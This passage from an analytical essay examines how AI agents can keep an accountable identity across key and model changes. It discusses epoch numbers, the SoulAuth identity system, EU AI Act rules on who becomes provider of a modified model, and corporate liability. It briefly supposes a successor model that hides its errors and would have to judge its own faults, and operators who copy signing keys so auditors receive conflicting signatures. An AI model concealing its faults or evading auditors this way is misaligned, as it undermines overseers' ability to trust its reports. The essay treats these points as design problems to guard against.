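A human operator supervised the Muse tests, and the sums were easy. The results show that the records survived the moves, but not that an agent behaves the same way with a different model, and Zhao and Zhao don't claim otherwise.

The epoch number also works only on software that checks it. An operator could copy the folder and its signing key before step 1 and run them on a machine that ignores the epoch number. The auditor would then receive valid signatures from both installations. Zhao and Zhao say their design does not cover such copies, and that stopping them would require something external, such as an authority service or revoking the copied credentials. A public ledger listing the agent's current epoch number and public key could do this if the auditor checked it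 before accepting a signature.

### Changing the key but not the signer

An identity that lasts for years will need new keys, because keys leak and algorithms become outdated. Suzuki's agent can't replace a stolen key without losing its identity. With a separate identity record, the owner can replace the key and keep the same identity.

*SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds an identity system around this distinction. Each human or long-lived AI has a permanent entry, called an ActorIdentity. The system attaches keys, accounts, login sessions and running programs to that entry, and these can change without creating a new entry. Similar names or email addresses don't prove that two entries belong to the same party.

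Suppose A's entry lists key *K*₁ until March, when the operator replaces it with *K*₂. The auditor holds a promise that A signed with *K*₁ in January. That promise still belongs to A's entry, and A can now sign its report with *K*₂. Wang and colleagues require past events to stay attached to the entry they belonged to at the time, so that later edits can't change who appears to have signed. The table shows how keys and identities can change separately when a system keeps such entries.

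| Event | Key | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| The operator replaces an old key | New | Same |
| B takes over A's record through an authorised migration | Same or new | Same |
| A firm copies A's record to start an independent agent | New | New |
| An operator gives A's key to an unrelated agent | Same | Different, though signatures don't reveal it |

Because keys can be replaced, anyone who can edit A's entry can add their own key and sign as A without stealing *K*₁ or *K*₂. Requiring the old key's signature on every replacement would be no safer, because a thief with the old key could authorize the next one. An independent registrar could approve and publish each change, but everyone would have to trust the registrar.

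Wang and colleagues also separate proving who an agent is from deciding what it may do. A valid login as A doesn't by itself give A permission to make promises for a company. Their published software, version 0.1.0, only partly follows the design. One remaining gap is in attaching past events to the permanent entry, the feature the auditor would need most.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

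Regulators have to decide who is responsible for a modified model. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover when a firm that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

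Suppose A's training took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An outside firm would become a provider if it used more than 10²⁴ operations to modify A. Fine-tuning A with 10²² operations would be far below that limit.

If the firm does not know how much computing power the original took, fixed thresholds apply, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. These figures could change, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's plans for the year.

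A firm whose changes exceed the threshold generally has to document only those changes and the data it added. But if the original is a systemic-risk model, the firm takes on all the duties for that category, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

These rules allocate duties and don't decide whether two models are the same party. Orrick's law firm summary, *EU Commission* (2025), explains that the one-third rule applies only to outsiders. Further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. If A's developer turned A into B with half the original computing power, B would count as the same model, but an outside firm that did exactly the same training would become the provider of a new one, even if the weights came out identical.

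Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a model's character has changed. Hao and Ho changed what models meant by "I" using 1,200 short dialogues, which would take far less computing power than the threshold. The guidelines apply only to the AI Act, not to other EU laws, such as those on liability, so the auditor couldn't rely on them to show that B owes A's report. They also aren't legally binding, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

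### Testing a party that isn't a model

An A-corp passes the exclusive control test almost by definition, because the law would treat whoever holds the master key as the A-corp. Its signatures are therefore easy to enforce but poor evidence of what any particular AI concluded. Whoever can promote an installation or add a key controls a persistent agent or a SoulAuth entry.

None of these designs passes model binding, since each lets the model change while the identity stays the same. Zhao and Zhao recorded the model names their software reported, but had no attestation of those names and don't know which model Muse was using. An operator could add an attestation or a proof of inference to each statement. The auditor would then know both who owed the report and which weights produced it.

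Unlike the technical designs, the A-corp supports a single history by making one legal entity liable for what its authorized AIs promise. Suppose two of its AIs, both with permission to sign, make conflicting promises about B's faults, one to the auditor and one to the firm selling B. Both promises bind the A-corp, so it has to break one and pay damages, as a company would if two of its managers signed conflicting contracts. Nothing prevents the conflict or reveals it early, but the A-corp can't escape liability by blaming a copy. Damages work for promises that money can make good, up to the value of the A-corp's assets. They do much less about conflicting statements of fact, such as "B hides its errors" and "I found no faults in B", unless someone relies on the false one and can prove a loss. The persistent agent has a single history only while every installation respects the epoch number.

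These designs are strongest on continuity. The A-corp's contracts stay in force through any change of model, and the rules for a persistent agent's succession are settled before the change happens. The owner or custodian still chooses the successor, but that choice doesn't cancel the promise. A developer who owned the A-corp might try to move its assets out before the report was due, although existing laws against hiding assets from creditors would give the auditor some protection. If B were now running the A-corp, the A-corp could keep its promise by hiring an unrelated model to examine B, so B wouldn't have to judge its own faults.
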